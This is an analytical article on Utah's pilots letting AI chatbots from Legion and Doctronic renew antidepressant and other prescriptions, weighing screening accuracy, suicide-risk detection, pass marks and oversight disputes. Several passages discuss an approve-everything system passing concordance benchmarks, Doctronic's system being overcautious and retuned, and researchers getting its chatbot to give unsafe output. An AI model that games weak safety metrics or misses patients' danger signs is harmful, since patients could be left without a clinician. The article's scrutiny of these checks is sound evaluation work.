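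The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says any future proposal for AI to issue new prescriptions must have "deterministic, rules-based guardrails", but it does not use that wording for renewal pilots such as Legion's. Neither the state's summaries nor the founders' launch post names the language model, gives the exact questions or reports how often the system misses a problem.

MacWaters said Legion does not want to build its AI doctor as "a black box that does everything", according to ChatAI's *AI-Powered Prescription Refills Roll Out for Mental Health Care*. He described a combination of AI, doctors and a clinic. That addresses a worry about software working alone, but not Kious's complaint that outsiders can't see how the software reaches its decisions.

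### Asking the wrong question

Patients are much more likely to mention a side effect if someone asks about it. In *SSRI-induced sexual dysfunction* (1997), Angel Montejo-González and colleagues studied 344 patients in Spain taking one of four antidepressants, three of which are now on Legion's list. 14% brought up sexual problems themselves, but 58% reported them when a doctor asked directly.

Psychiatrists often don't ask about side effects, or don't write down the answer. In *Underrecognition of clinically significant side effects in depressed outpatients* (2010), Mark Zimmerman and colleagues gave 300 patients a side-effects checklist and compared it with their psychiatrists' notes. The patients reported 20 times as many side effects as the psychiatrists had recorded. Even when the researchers counted only frequent or very bothersome side effects, the patients reported two to three times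 as many.

This is good evidence for the chatbot, which can ask every patient about every listed side effect each time. But a checklist finds only the problems it asks about, and the published descriptions of Legion's questions do not mention changes in a patient's life, such as a separation or heavier drinking. A language model could ask about these and follow up on the answers.

One safeguard MacWaters lists is the short list of drugs the chatbot can renew. It makes a missed question less dangerous because it excludes drugs such as lithium, which can become toxic if the level in the blood rises. But it does little for a patient whose main danger comes from her illness or circumstances.

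### Problems the patient doesn't recognise

Mania is the hardest condition for a questionnaire to detect because it can impair a person's judgement of her own state. *The Altman Self-Rating Mania Scale* (Altman et al., 1997) tested five questions about mood, confidence, sleep, speech and activity on about 100 psychiatric patients. The questions correctly identified about 86% of the patients with mania and 87% of those without it. But many of these patients were already ill enough to be diagnosed with mania, and a person in the first days of an episode is harder to identify.

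Another form, the Mood Disorder Questionnaire, asks whether someone has ever had symptoms of mania. In 2000, Robert Hirschfeld and colleagues reported that it had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 90% among psychiatric outpatients. In the general population, their 2003 paper *Validity of the Mood Disorder Questionnaire* found a specificity of 97% but a sensitivity of only 28%, meaning the form missed nearly three-quarters of the people with bipolar disorder.

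Legion's patients probably fall between those two groups. They are all in treatment, but the pilot excludes some drugs, so those with bipolar disorder will often be undiagnosed. A clinician on a video call might notice such a patient talking unusually fast, and a chatbot might detect very long messages sent at four in the morning. Neither Legion nor the state has said that Legion's chatbot checks for such signs.

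Patients can also misread side effects. An older patient whose medication has lowered her blood sodium may feel tired and confused and think the cause is her age. That confusion may make her other answers less reliable too.

MacWaters's other safeguards include escalation, which patients can request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also says that patients in "any active pilot" can ask for a free telehealth consultation with a physician at any hour. Both can help a worried patient, but someone who mistakes early mania for recovery has no reason to ask for either.

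The pharmacist is a stronger safeguard against drug interactions. The published triggers do not name interactions, although the state's rules for renewal pilots require a referral when the patient's status suggests "a possible medication-related problem". A pharmacist who dispenses both paroxetine and tamoxifen can see the two drugs in one record. According to Drug Topics, the order must also show that it came from an automated system, so she knows a clinician may not have looked at it. She could still miss a drug the patient gets elsewhere, though the chatbot could ask about it. Ibuprofen from a supermarket, for example, raises the risk of bleeding when taken with an SSRI.

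### Suicidal thoughts and inaccurate answers

Questions about suicidal thoughts identify people at higher risk. In *Does Response on the PHQ-9 Depression Questionnaire Predict Subsequent Suicide Attempt or Suicide Death?* (2013), Gregory Simon and colleagues followed more than 84,000 outpatients of an American health system. About 0.4% of those who reported no thoughts of death or self-harm attempted suicide within a year, compared with about 4% of those who reported such thoughts nearly every day.

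However, many people who later die by suicide answer "no". Samantha Louzon and colleagues examined the same question among patients of the US veterans' health system in *Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide Among VA Patients?* (2016). They found that about 72% of those who died by suicide had answered "not at all" the last time they were asked.

Catherine McHugh and colleagues (2019) combined 71 studies in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*. Asking about suicidal thoughts identified 41% of the people who later died by suicide (sensitivity) and correctly ruled out 86% of those who did not (specificity). Among patients outside psychiatric care, it identified only 22% of those who later died by suicide.

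The studies behind these figures measured deaths that often came months or years after patients answered, so the figures do not mean that the chatbot would miss most patients who have suicidal thoughts when they request a renewal. Some of the people who answered "no" were hiding suicidal thoughts, but others answered truthfully and became suicidal later. Even a truthful "no" therefore gives limited reassurance about the coming months, and a patient with a 90-day supply might not be asked again for three months.

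A computer may have an advantage with patients who would hide such thoughts. *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler, 1996) combined 39 studies and found that people disclosed more on a computer, especially when the alternative was a face-to-face interview. *It's Only a Computer* (Gale Lucas and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which 239 people talked to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed software alone was running it were less afraid to disclose things about themselves than those who thought a person was controlling it.

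Legion's patients will have to identify themselves, and they will want their prescriptions renewed. *Importance of Anonymity to Encourage Honest Reporting in Mental Health Screening After Combat Deployment* (Warner et al., 2011) compared two sets of answers from American soldiers returning from Iraq. The soldiers went through the army's routine health screening, which went on their records, and many then completed an anonymous survey. They reported depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often in the anonymous survey. A patient who has just given Legion her identity document and a selfie is in a position more like that of a soldier in the routine screening. If she knows that an honest answer could delay her tablets, she may be no franker with a chatbot than with her doctor.

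Not relying on "a single self-reported answer," as MacWaters put it, could help identify these patients. A patient who denies suicidal thoughts might still report feeling hopeless and having stopped sleeping, and the system could refer her because of those answers. The state says renewal systems must also refer cases with conflicting information. Neither safeguard would work if the patient gave reassuring answers to every question.

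### Changing answers until the refill is granted

Software could guard against Kious's last worry better than many clinics do. If a patient admitted to thoughts of self-harm, then restarted and answered "no", Legion should be able to link the two attempts through its identity check, keep the first answer and send the case to a clinician. It could also avoid telling the patient which answer led to the referral. MacWaters's statement does not show whether the system does either. If it treated each attempt as a new request, all the later safeguards would rely on the changed answers.

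Patients also mislead human clinicians. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information to Clinicians* (Andrea Gurmankin Levy and colleagues, 2018) reports surveys of two groups of American adults, in which 81% of one group and 61% of the other had withheld something relevant from a clinician. Many said they did not want to be judged or lectured, which may be less of a concern with a chatbot.

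Some people will try harder than others to get past the safeguards. Outside researchers made Doctronic's public chatbot give unsafe output, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says the Utah pilot's guardrails "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". A patient who changes one answer because she is nearly out of sertraline is much closer to a typical user than to a security researcher, so testers would need to simulate her behaviour separately.

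### Language models in tests

Researchers have tested language models on suicide risk mostly with written examples, not real patients. Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, had 13 clinicians rate the risk level of 30 hypothetical questions about suicide. They then asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. None of the models directly answered the questions in the highest-risk group, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those in the lowest. The models did not reliably distinguish between the levels of risk in the middle. Many of the difficult cases for a renewal system would fall in this middle range, such as a patient who says she is "fine, mostly".

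In a second study that year, *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, McBain and colleagues gave three models an existing test for counsellors, which involves judging possible replies to someone in distress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than trained mental-health professionals had in earlier research, GPT-4o scored about as well as counsellors with a master's degree, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about as well as untrained school staff. The choice of model clearly matters, so it is important to know which one Legion uses.

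*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Jared Moore and colleagues, 2025) compared how human therapists and chatbots replied to messages showing signs of several psychiatric problems, including mania. The therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time, while GPT-4o and the other general models did so at most about 80% of the time. The models were tested on replying as therapists, which is harder than deciding whether to call a clinician.

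In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health soon after its launch, varying 60 medical cases to produce 960 responses. The system recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies. Its crisis messages for suicidal patients were also inconsistent, and were sometimes missing in the more alarming cases. Most of the emergencies were physical, and Legion's system has an easier task because it can refer anything doubtful without deciding how urgent it is. But the inconsistent crisis messages are a good argument for fixed rules that don't depend on how a patient phrases her distress.

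Research on medication decisions has mostly been about choosing a treatment. In *Clinical decision support for bipolar depression using large language models*, Roy Perlis and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 50 written cases. When given extracts from treatment guidelines, the model picked the experts' preferred drug 51% of the time, compared with 23% without the extracts and about 23% for community clinicians. In 12% of the runs with the extracts, however, the model suggested at least one drug that the experts considered a poor or unsafe choice for that patient.

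The best evidence from real clinics comes from Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Robert Korom and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians whose work GPT-4o checked made 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Those clinicians still saw every patient and made every decision, which Legion's clinicians will not do.

Developers have since replaced almost all these models with much more capable ones, so a current model would probably make fewer errors than they did. In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote the standards itself, and it chose the conversations because they were hard, so the 9% that fell short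 is not an estimate of how often the model would fail ordinary patients.

None of these studies tested a system deciding whether to renew an antidepressant. Doctronic's early results come closer to that task. After about three months and two monthly reports, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said the company had rated its system's disagreements with clinicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. The office did not say in that update how many disagreements there were, or how often the AI would have renewed a drug when the clinician would not. The second figure would show most directly whether the system was missing patients who needed a clinician.

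Average results can also hide differences between patients. The American Psychiatric Association warns that AI prescribing tools could worsen disparities if their training data represent some groups poorly. In anecdotal feedback to the state, users have praised Doctronic's support for several languages. That could help a Spanish speaker describe her symptoms more precisely than she could to an English-speaking doctor, provided the system recognises distress as well in Spanish as in English.

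### An illustration with 10,000 requests

Even a fairly accurate screen will miss some people and send many others to a clinician needlessly. The figures below are invented, because Legion has no results yet. In this example, 100 of every 10,000 requests come from patients who need a clinician.

| | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 95% | Sensitivity 95%, specificity 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients correctly sent to a clinician | 80 | 95 |
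| Patients missed | 20 | 5 |
| Patients sent on needlessly | 495 | 1,485 |
| All requests sent to a clinician | 575 | 1,580 |

Only about one in seven patients the first screen sends to a clinician needs one. The second screen misses 15 fewer patients but refers nearly a thousand more who are well. If 400 patients needed a clinician instead of 100, which would be closer to ANTLER's monthly relapse rate, the first screen would miss 80 of them.

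The more cautious screen looks better for patients. A needless referral takes some of a well patient's time, while a missed referral could leave a suicidal patient with a fresh supply of tablets and no call from a clinician. But needless referrals also take up clinicians' time. If each referral takes ten minutes, the cautious screen would use about 263 hours of clinicians' time for every 10,000 requests. If clinicians now spend five minutes on each renewal, the chatbot would save them 833 hours, far more than the referrals would use. If they spend one minute, it would save only 167 hours, and they would lose time overall.

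Legion would save money by referring fewer patients, because it would have to pay a clinician for each referral while subscribers pay the same $19 a month either way. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it writes agreements so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less". The office does not explain how an agreement removes that saving, but it does require companies to treat a referral as the tool working correctly.

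### Compared with a signature

A chatbot that misses 20 of every 100 patients who need a clinician could make some patients safer and others less safe, depending on what it replaces. Often it will replace a clinician who signs a request without seeing or questioning the patient. If that clinician would have caught only 30 of the 100, the chatbot would reduce the number missed from 70 to 20. If it replaced a proper appointment at which a doctor would have caught 90, the number missed would double from 10 to 20. These figures are also invented.

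Doctors miss many of these patients even when they see them in person. *Clinical diagnosis of depression in primary care* (2009), by Alex Mitchell and colleagues, pooled studies of family doctors and found that, without a questionnaire, they identified about half of the patients who had depression. Levis and colleagues reported 88% for the nine-question form. *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm* (2019), by Rachael Woodford and colleagues, found that clinicians identified about 31% of the patients who later harmed themselves.

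A clinician working through a queue of requests has the patient's chart, which the chatbot may lack. The chart might show a recent emergency department visit, a new diagnosis or a note about an earlier manic episode. Electronic records also warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations, but Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, depending on the study. Many of those alerts were trivial, and Legion's clinicians could likewise start ignoring the chatbot's referrals if too many were needless.

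The right comparison for the woman in eastern Utah depends on what her family doctor would have done. If he would have renewed her sertraline from his inbox, the chatbot's questions are an extra check, though one made without what he knows about her. If he would have insisted on seeing her, she loses that visit unless her six-monthly visit is due.

The chatbot could also ask the questions while a clinician made the final decision, as in the first stage of Legion's pilot. A clinic that kept this arrangement permanently would probably catch more of the patients who need a clinician than one that relied on a quick signature or a chatbot alone, especially if the clinician also had the chart. It would save less of the clinician's time than letting the chatbot decide, but reading a completed questionnaire takes far less time than an appointment.

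## Whether the pilot tests safety well enough

Kious said that patients deserve more rigorous testing before anyone asks them to use AI renewals. Utah officials say supervised use is itself the test. After the Medical Licensing Board asked for Doctronic's pilot to be suspended, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) described each agreement as "a controlled test" of one way of delivering a regulated service.

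The two sides have less to argue about while a clinician checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, because the chatbot can't renew a prescription on its own. The harder question is whether a good score during that period justifies letting it work alone. Utah's pass marks mostly measure how the system handles easy cases, even though they look strict.

### Three stages of review

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of Legion's agreement sets out three stages:

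| Requests | What a clinician checks | Agreement (concordance) needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 | Every case, before the order goes to the pharmacy | Above 98% |
| Next 1,000 | Every case, afterwards | Above 99% |
| All later requests | A random sample each month | No further stage |

The summary does not give the size of the monthly sample. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement* with Doctronic sets that company's sample at 5% to 10% of renewals, and Legion's may be similar. If Legion's chatbot renewed 2,000 prescriptions a month and ten of them should have gone to a clinician, a sample of that size would contain, on average, at most one of the ten.

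Critics of Doctronic's pilot object to this gradual withdrawal of doctors. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warned that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*, which describes an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, states that the system should begin deciding without direct human oversight after 250 cases. That omits the next 1,000 cases, which doctors still review one by one. State officials told the board that Doctronic's doctors would review these cases "soon after" the system issued the prescription, so they may find a mistake after the patient has started taking the tablets. The summary of Legion's agreement gives no deadline for these reviews.

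Legion's terms are stricter than Doctronic's in requiring a minimum concordance rate, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that missing a benchmark "stops the advance". Doctronic's agreement uses the same 250 and 1,000 cases and lists concordance as one of its measures, but sets no minimum.

### What the pass marks can show

Legion can have at most four disagreements on the first 250 requests to score above 98%, and at most nine on the next 1,000 to score above 99%.

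How hard that is depends on how many patients need a clinician. If 5 in every 1,000 requests should be stopped, a program that approved every request would still score 99.5%. A system could therefore score very well without being able to identify the requests that should be stopped, which is the ability patients most need it to have.

The table gives the odds that an approve-everything program would pass, assuming that reviewers recognise every request that ought to be stopped.

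| Requests that ought to be stopped | Average score | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 1,000 | 99.5% | 99% | 96% |
| 10 in 1,000 | 99% | 89% | 41% |
| 20 in 1,000 | 98% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 40 in 1,000 | 96% | 3% | Almost none |

So a useless system would fail the pilot's pass marks if patients who need a clinician were fairly common. They may be, since about 4% of the patients who stayed on their drug in the ANTLER trial relapsed each month. But reviewers also have to notice these patients. If 20 in 1,000 requests ought to be stopped and reviewers recognised only a quarter of them, a program that approved every request would again have a 96% chance of passing.

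The number of patients tested could also be much smaller than 1,250. Doctronic's agreement counted patients, while Legion's counts requests, and one person can make several. If every patient renewed monthly for six months, about 208 people would make all 1,250 requests in the two stages. The state would learn less from their repeat requests than from requests by new patients.

Serious harm is even harder to measure because it is rare. If nobody came to serious harm in 1,250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 420 (the 95% upper bound, meaning the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no harm). But clinicians screen the first 250 renewals before any patient gets the drug, so those cases don't show how safe the chatbot is without that check. The remaining 1,000 cases could rule out only a rate above about 1 in 330.

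Suicide attempts illustrate the problem. In Simon and colleagues' study of American outpatients, about 0.4% of those who reported no thoughts of death or self-harm attempted suicide within a year. If each of the 1,250 requests were for a 30-day supply, they would cover about 103 years of treatment. At that rate, the state should expect fewer than one attempt, and still fewer than one if the chatbot doubled the risk.

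### Missed danger signs

Neither the state's summary nor TechRepublic's account of the agreement lists a separate pass mark for missed danger signs. If the chatbot fails to refer a patient with suicidal thoughts or signs of mania, that counts as one disagreement, the same as any other. Legion could renew prescriptions for four patients with early mania in the first stage and still pass if its reviewers agreed with everything else.

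The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says a company advances only if it meets its benchmarks "and performs well against them", so the state could hold Legion back over a few grave mistakes even if the company met them. But a patient deciding whether to trust the pilot can't know how officials would use that discretion.

Utah has written a clearer rule for Nolla Health, whose AI may diagnose and treat mild acne. Two independent physicians must approve every prescription at first, and Nolla can't apply to advance to the next stage until its system has handled hundreds of cases without missing a hard stop, a condition that requires the AI to halt. The state is stricter with Nolla because its system starts new treatments, but missing a sign of mania is usually more dangerous than missing a reason to avoid an acne cream. Nolla needs only 95% concordance, a lower threshold than Legion's,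 but its rule is probably a better test of whether the system catches the most important cases.

It is also unclear how Legion's score treats referrals. If a clinician thinks the chatbot referred a well patient needlessly, that might count as a disagreement. The system could then fail for being too cautious, and Legion would have a reason to make it refer fewer people. If the score covers only the renewals that the chatbot approves, Legion could raise it by referring every doubtful case, which is safer for patients but saves clinicians less time. Doctronic has to report its agreement rates for accepted and denied requests separately, which is a simple way to show whether a system is cautious or careless.

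### What the reviewer can't see either

If a man hides his suicidal thoughts from the chatbot, it could renew his escitalopram, and a clinician who reads his reassuring answers could approve the renewal. The case would count as agreement even though both made the same mistake. Legion's published terms don't require the reviewer to speak to the patient or look at anything the chatbot didn't have.

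Hurried reviewers can also produce a high score. Someone who sees the chatbot's recommendation before reading the case may lean towards it, especially after 200 sensible ones in a row. The state's office has since drafted a law that addresses part of this problem. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft of 24 November defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. That would rule out approving a batch unread, but it would not help a careful reviewer who has only the patient's misleading answers to go on.

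Concordance also doesn't measure what happens to patients afterwards. Legion's monthly reports must include complaints and adverse health outcomes, but the company can report only those it learns about. Doctronic's agreement makes this limit explicit by requiring reports only of harm "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who became manic, went to hospital and stopped using the service might never appear in the figures.

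The pilot also has no comparison group, although the state defends AI renewals largely by comparing them with ordinary care. In its May memorandum on Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Telehealth companies also renew long-term drugs for people whose records they don't have. The office argues that requiring Doctronic to obtain full medical records would hold it to a standard that several of these services don't meet.

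That is a fair objection to demanding perfection from the chatbot. But the memorandum acknowledges that the comparison is incomplete, since a pharmacist talks to the patient in person and may remember her. A trial could check the claim that AI renewals are about as safe as ordinary ones if it also followed similar patients who renew in the usual way, but Utah's pilots don't do this.

### What Doctronic had shown before launch

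Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, which compared its AI with board-certified clinicians. Doctronic's co-founders, Pavelle and Oskowitz, were among its authors. The AI and the clinician agreed on the most likely diagnosis in 81% of cases and on the treatment plan in 99.2%. When their diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the AI's in 36.1% of cases.

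The patients in the study had new complaints, so it never tested whether the AI could tell when a long-term drug no longer suited someone. The AI and the clinician chose different diagnoses in nearly a fifth of the visits, but their treatments were almost always compatible. A clinician and a chatbot might likewise agree to renew sertraline even if their assessments of the patient's condition were quite different.

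Mello's March analysis in JAMA Health Forum, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards, including the physicians' review of the first 250 patients. But it also found thin evidence before launch, no independent evaluation, and no plan to publish the results of Doctronic's own evaluation.

Legion might have stronger evidence than Doctronic had, but the state's summary of its agreement mentions none. The Utah Office of AI Policy's form for new applicants, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, asks for "any evidence the product will work as intended" and accepts academic literature, earlier tests or experience with similar products, but sets no minimum. The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* adds that outside reviewers assess each full proposal and that officials try to make the product fail before signing an agreement.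 It also says the office will generally accept a firm promise to add a safeguard later. Neither document requires a company to show, before its first patient, how often its system misses someone who needs a doctor.

### Doctronic's first five months

The state has published more about Doctronic than Mello expected. In its three-month update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had heard of no serious safety incidents. The office had agreed with Doctronic to collect the main safety figures first and economic and public-health outcomes later, so it had no robust evidence of benefit.

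Officials told the Medical Licensing Board on 21 April that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care", because a physician still reviewed every decision. On 6 May, the office wrote in a memorandum that nobody could yet say with confidence how safe AI renewals are in the real world, partly because the people who choose to use them may differ from other patients. Both statements can be true, because a doctor's review can keep patients safe while leaving open how safe they would be without it.

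In May, the state released results for the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report them as percentages, which the table converts to approximate numbers per 1,000 requests.

| The AI's decision | The doctors' view | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
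| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second did not | 43 |
| Renew | Both doctors wanted more information | 22 |
| Refer to a doctor | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| Refer to a doctor | Doctor thought this overly cautious | 87 |

Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on an economics blog, called the review "very reasonable". It noted that when the AI recommended a renewal, at least one of two physicians agreed 97% of the time. The figure is correct, but Doctronic's method of reaching it favours the AI. A second doctor looked at a recommended renewal only if the first had doubts, so the second opinion could raise the score but never lower it. Another doctor might have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first doctor approved. The first doctor agreed with the AI's recommendation to renew 91% of the time.

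On these figures, Doctronic's system would have failed Legion's first stage, which requires more than 98% agreement. The first doctor agreed with the system in about 85% of cases, counting both renewals and referrals, and even the 97% figure is below the requirement.

This doesn't mean that Doctronic's system was unsafe. The information doctors asked for was sometimes a laboratory result, and they may have approved the renewal once they had it. Legion's formulary leaves out drugs that need new blood tests, so its reviewers should make fewer such requests. Doctors also disagree with one another. In about two-thirds of the cases where the first doctor hesitated, the second did not. If two psychiatrists reading the same answers would differ in 3% of cases, a chatbot that matched its reviewer more than 99% of the time would agree with the reviewer more often than another psychiatrist would. That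 might mean the cases were easy, or that the reviewer was no longer reading them closely.

The results are also limited because Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. Neither article reports results for antidepressants separately from those for blood-pressure tablets or inhalers, so the figures can't show how the AI handles patients like Legion's.

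### Rules that changed along the way

Doctronic's original agreement required doctors to check renewals in advance for the first 250 patients, whatever drugs they took. That rule could have let the AI renew antidepressants without a doctor checking first after 240 prescriptions for blood pressure and ten for depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires 250 filled prescriptions for each group of medications before that group can move past advance review, and the office must still approve the move. It also removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and the headache remedy butalbital from the pilot's drug list.

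These changes support the argument for a supervised trial, because officials found weaknesses and acted on them while doctors were still checking every request. But the new rule applies to Doctronic, and Legion's summary still gives a single total of 250. Nearly all of Legion's drugs treat depression or anxiety, so they might count as one group even under that rule. If most early users take sertraline or escitalopram, the chatbot could finish the first stage with very few patients on paroxetine or venlafaxine, the drugs on its list that are hardest to stop suddenly.

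Companies can also change their systems. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that doctors have judged some of its referrals overly cautious. In a note to the results that TechTarget quotes, the office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Tuning would save doctors' time, but the system would then differ slightly from the one they had checked. According to TechTarget, Mello worries that vendors may make significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it got at the start. Legion may well replace its underlying language model during a year-long pilot. The summary of its agreement doesn't specify whether a new model would have to repeat the 250 and 1,000 cases.

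### Who checks the figures

Legion will produce its own score. The agreement requires the reviewers to be licensed in Utah, according to TechRepublic, but neither that article nor the state's summary mentions a requirement that they be independent of the company. Legion can't move to cheaper supervision until the reviewers agree with its software more than 98% of the time, so it has a financial interest in their agreement, though reviewers on its payroll may still be honest.

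Utah law requires the office to audit every participant while an agreement is in force. The office says it verifies the companies' key figures "rather than accepting them", but it doesn't explain how. It could verify the concordance rate by recalculating it from Legion's spreadsheet, but it would learn much more by having another psychiatrist reread the cases.

Outside evaluation has grown since Mello's article. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review of Doctronic's results. In October, Utah approved three more pilots, for prescription renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*; Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The office now says that third-party evaluators will vet new proposals clinically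 and technically. Legion signed in March, so this vetting doesn't cover its original application, but the state could ask for it before granting an extension.

The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* also describes quarterly public reports. These should at least give the pilot's current stage, the results that allowed it to advance and a general description of the cases in which a reviewer disagreed with the AI. They should also compare the rate of disagreement between the AI and a doctor to the rate between two doctors, which would make a score like 98% much easier to interpret. The office says it "expects" these reports, but Legion's summary mentions only monthly reports to the state.

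By law, the office must report its findings to the Legislature in a public document before 30 November each year. The 2026 report could cover Doctronic's later results but might include none from Legion, which had not yet treated a patient under its agreement.

### A stronger test

The quickest way for Utah to learn much more from the pilot, while keeping its three stages, would be to test the chatbot on actors before launch, when a mistake harms nobody. The actors could play patients with early mania, a new pregnancy or suicidal thoughts that they mention only in passing, and some could start over and change their answers. If it referred all of 300 such cases, the state could be fairly confident that the chatbot misses fewer than 1 in 100 cases of that kind. If 5 in 1,000 real requests involved such a case, Legion would have to process 60,000 requests to see 300 of them. Actors can't reproduce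 every way in which a real patient might hide or misread symptoms, but testing with them would meet much of Kious's demand.

Once real patients were using the service, psychiatrists from outside the company could call a random sample of those whose renewals the chatbot had approved. They would interview each patient without seeing the patient's answers to the chatbot or knowing what it had decided. The calls could reveal mistakes that both the chatbot and its reviewer made, because the psychiatrists would have information that neither had. Two psychiatrists could each assess some of the same patients to show how often psychiatrists disagree in these assessments.

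Measuring how the pilot affects patients requires a comparison group. Admitting people from Legion's waiting list at random, which could reveal gaps in treatment, would also provide one. Researchers could use questionnaires, pharmacy records and hospital records to follow the people admitted early and those still waiting, including anyone who left the service. If 20% of patients renewing in the usual way became depressed again within six months, the trial would need about 1,100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 25%. Utah has enough patients for a trial of that size, since 436,000 adults were receiving mental-health treatment there at the last official count, but Legion may not be able to run one in the eleven weeks left on its agreement.

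Detecting the rarest harms would require a much bigger study. Researchers would have to follow nearly 6,000 people in each group for a year to detect a doubling of suicide attempts from 0.4% to 0.8% a year. No first pilot could do that, and ordinary renewals have never had to pass such a test. The state could instead track these harms through hospital records across all its renewal pilots for as long as they run, and keep doctors reviewing a larger share of cases until there is enough data to detect these harms.

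## Who should approve such systems and who answers for harm

In Utah, the Office of AI Policy and the Division of Professional Licensing decide together whether an AI system may treat patients and when it may do so with less supervision. In April, most members of the Medical Licensing Board protested that the two agencies had let AI into medical practice without asking them.

They protested Doctronic's pilot and did not mention Legion, although the state had posted Legion's agreement about three weeks earlier. Suspending Doctronic would not have affected Legion, but most of their reasons would apply to any company whose software renews prescriptions.

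### The board's letter and the state's reply

Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter of 20 April. Eight were physicians and three were physician assistants, though Axios described all 11 as doctors. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the pilot only after patients could use it. The signers supported the Legislature's wish to explore AI, but they wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every proposal before launch. They argued that each renewal requires a new clinical decision about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. They accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to protect patients.

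The board's chair, family physician Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news. Speaking only for himself, he described the state's message as "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it", according to the Associated Press. The state had time to tell the board first. It signed the agreement in October 2025 and announced it on 6 January, according to OPEN MINDS's *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*.

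The heads of the two agencies replied the next day and declined to suspend the pilot, mainly because a physician still reviewed every renewal. They added that the Legislature had created the AI office to run such tests, and that medical professionals had suggested many changes to Doctronic's plan before launch and the state had adopted a good number of them. The Utah Department of Commerce also reminded the board that it serves "in an advisory capacity", and objected that members should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting, in keeping with the intent of Utah's open-meetings law.

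The state had the stronger legal position, since the board has no veto over these agreements, but the board had a fair complaint about how the state had used its power. Officials chose the medical reviewers themselves, whereas the board is a standing body that meets in public. The state's main reason for refusing would also stop applying once Doctronic moved to fully automated renewals, which it expected to do soon, and the board was worried about what would happen after that move.

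### Support for the board

In May the consumer organisation Public Citizen backed the board and asked for a broader suspension. The board wanted the state to suspend one programme, but Public Citizen described the letter as a call to suspend "AI-enabled prescription renewal systems" in general, which would include Legion's. It also argued that the AI office "is not a medical licensing authority" and should defer to the board on medical questions.

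That argument leaves out the Division of Professional Licensing, which does license Utah's doctors and signed both agreements. But the Division and the AI office both belong to the Department of Commerce, whose director has publicly promoted the Doctronic pilot, so the Division's signature is a weaker check than an outside body's approval would be.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, wrote to the board on 25 June, also about Doctronic. It urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed that they were safe, effective and fair to different groups of patients, but it did not ask for a suspension. The College wanted the evidence to cover how often the system missed something important, as well as how often it agreed with a doctor.

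Under the college's approach, Legion could process its first 250 requests because a clinician would check each one before the order went out, but Legion's own concordance score would not be enough for it to move to the next stage. Public Citizen's approach would not allow Legion to start.

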